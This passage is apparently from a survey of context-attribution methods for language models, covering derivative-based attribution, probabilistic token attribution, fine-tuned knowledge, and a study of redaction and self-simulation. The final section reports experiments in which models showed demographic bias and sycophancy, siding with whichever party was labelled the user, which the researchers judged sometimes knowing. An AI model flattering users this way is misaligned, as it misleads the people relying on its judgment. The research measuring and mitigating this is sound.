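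calls to the model. For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 if we ignore constant factors, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. The algorithm calculates derivatives along random directions, so each call provides information about all the tokens at once. It then deletes the tokens with the most uncertain estimates one at a time to get their exact values.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can handle every stable function with fewer calls, apart from a constant factor, unless the prompt is so short that deleting each token in turn takes fewer. Faster methods may still exist for special cases, such as responses that depend on very few sources. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services don't usually provide.

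Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer. They deleted that item directly and estimated the effects of the other 11. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier technique. They call the experiment minimal and note that deleting each of the 12 items in turn may be faster. The experiment doesn't show whether long prompts are stable. Even a perfect estimate would give each museum sentence a score close to zero, since that is its true leave-one-out value.

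### Averaging over other possible tokens

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat a hidden token as unknown instead of deleting it. Their score compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average over all tokens t that could stand in the same position:

A = log [ p(R | prompt) / Σ_t p(R | prompt with t) · p(t | rest of the prompt) ].

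A language model predicts a token t only from the text before it, but p(t | rest), the probability of t given the rest of the prompt, also depends on the text after it. By Bayes' rule, p(t | rest) is proportional to p(t | text before) · p(text after | text before, t). The model can calculate both factors, so it can do conditional imputation without a second model such as BERT.

The sum includes the actual token, so if the rest of the prompt gives that token probability b, the denominator is at least b · p(R | prompt) and the score can't exceed log(1/b). When b is 0.95, the score is at most about 0.05. Repeated facts can therefore get low scores here too, because one copy makes the other easy to guess.

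A token has a negative score if the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in its place. In one test, the prompt labelled a text about the Cassini space probe "Passage" and asked when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled response, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. The calculation favoured an ending that suggested "Sentence", and when the researchers changed the label to that, the response began with the correct year.

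The test covered seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters. The formula sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, so it would take a lot of computation for long prompts.

### When the model already knows the fact

Deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the museum's opening time appeared in the training data, the model may answer correctly without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted that in such cases a source can support the response and still get a low score.

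Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created this situation deliberately. They built a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages, three from a collection they used to fine-tune the models and three from a collection the models had not been trained on. They then used ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods to compare attributions before and after fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models.

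The rankings of the passages changed considerably. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. By the standard formula for this measure, two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the lowest results are close to chance. Fine-tuning can alter more than a model's knowledge, so some of the change may have other causes.

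Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training collection, assuming that those passages would score lower. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant, that the model already learned its content in training, or that another passage repeats it.

The passages in these data often repeated the same information. For Qwen3 32B, keeping only the three passages ranked highest by the TracLLM method gave the full gain in accuracy from having the context. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information.

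Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a supporting passage the same importance whether or not the model already knows its content. That is reasonable if the score is used to choose which evidence a reader gets to check. But if the score is meant to measure whether the passage changed the response, it should fall when the model would give the same response without the passage. Hiding both the passage and the model's own knowledge of the fact would require a model that never learned it, which is a different predictor.

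### Asking a model to ignore information

Telling a chatbot to ignore part of its prompt seems easier than removing that part. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the two approaches. People are known to be bad at working out what they would have thought without a piece of knowledge, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models are too.

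The researchers used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote each scenario in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no", averaging over 50 calls for GPT-4.1 because its probabilities varied between identical calls.

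The table shows the average distance between each model's answer and its answer to the prompt without race or gender:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

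Every instruction moved the answers further from the ones the models gave without the information. Asking a model what it would have decided if it didn't know the information gave the worst result, although this request is the closest to the definition of F. A distance of 1.34 changes the odds by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 5.46 changes them by a factor of about 235.

The instructions reduced some differences between groups. With the redacted copy, neither race nor gender had a significant overall effect on either model's answers. But a model can treat groups alike and still answer differently from how it would have without the information. A model that answers "yes" to everyone shows no difference between groups, even if it would have answered "no" to many of them without the information. The instructions often made "yes" more likely in general, and the words they add to the prompt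 can themselves affect the answer.

A correction could overshoot in individual cases. GPT-4.1 favoured men in a scholarship scenario by 0.67 on the log-odds scale. When the researchers asked what it would have decided if it had not been told the applicant's gender or race, it favoured women by 1.95.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a copy of themselves that couldn't see the conversation. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy only 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 24%, and they almost never did so when told not to discriminate.

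They also failed to remove all the relevant information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in calls made under the instructions to ignore them or to imagine not knowing them, but 33% and 18% of these calls, respectively, still contained gendered pronouns. For Qwen, the figures were 78% and 65%. A pronoun such as "she" still reveals the person's gender, just as the visible columns of a category can reveal the value of a hidden one.

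The researchers then supplied a correctly redacted call and the copy's answer, so that they could test how the models used the result apart from these failures. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Under all three instructions, their final answers were closer to the ones given without the information than their answers with no instruction or tool had been, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

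A second experiment tested sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to side with the user. It used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts and labelled one as the user's. The researchers used every combination of label and account order, which made 240 prompts. Labelling a side as the user's raised the log-odds of the model siding with it by 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1.

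Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 against the user. The models rarely called a copy of themselves in these disputes, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

Christian and Mazor again gave each model the answer of a copy of itself, which saw only labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This greatly reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Qwen adopted the copy's answer 94% of the time when it favoured the user and 89% when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 83% and 76%. The researchers conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The final answer did still depend on which side was the user's, but this could happen without intent, because the model could still see which side that was.

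Telling a model to ignore a fact leaves the fact in the prompt, so the invariance condition may not hold. Running a copy of the model on a redacted prompt guarantees the condition, provided the redaction is complete and we use the copy's answer directly. If the original model, which sees the full prompt, can override that answer, the guarantee is lost.

The experiments required one-word answers, so the models had no room to reason before deciding. Christian and Mazor doubt that greater capability would solve the problem, because a more capable model is also harder to simulate. They tested only two models, too few to establish this. But anyone who can run a model on a redacted prompt can measure its answer directly instead of asking the model to predict it.
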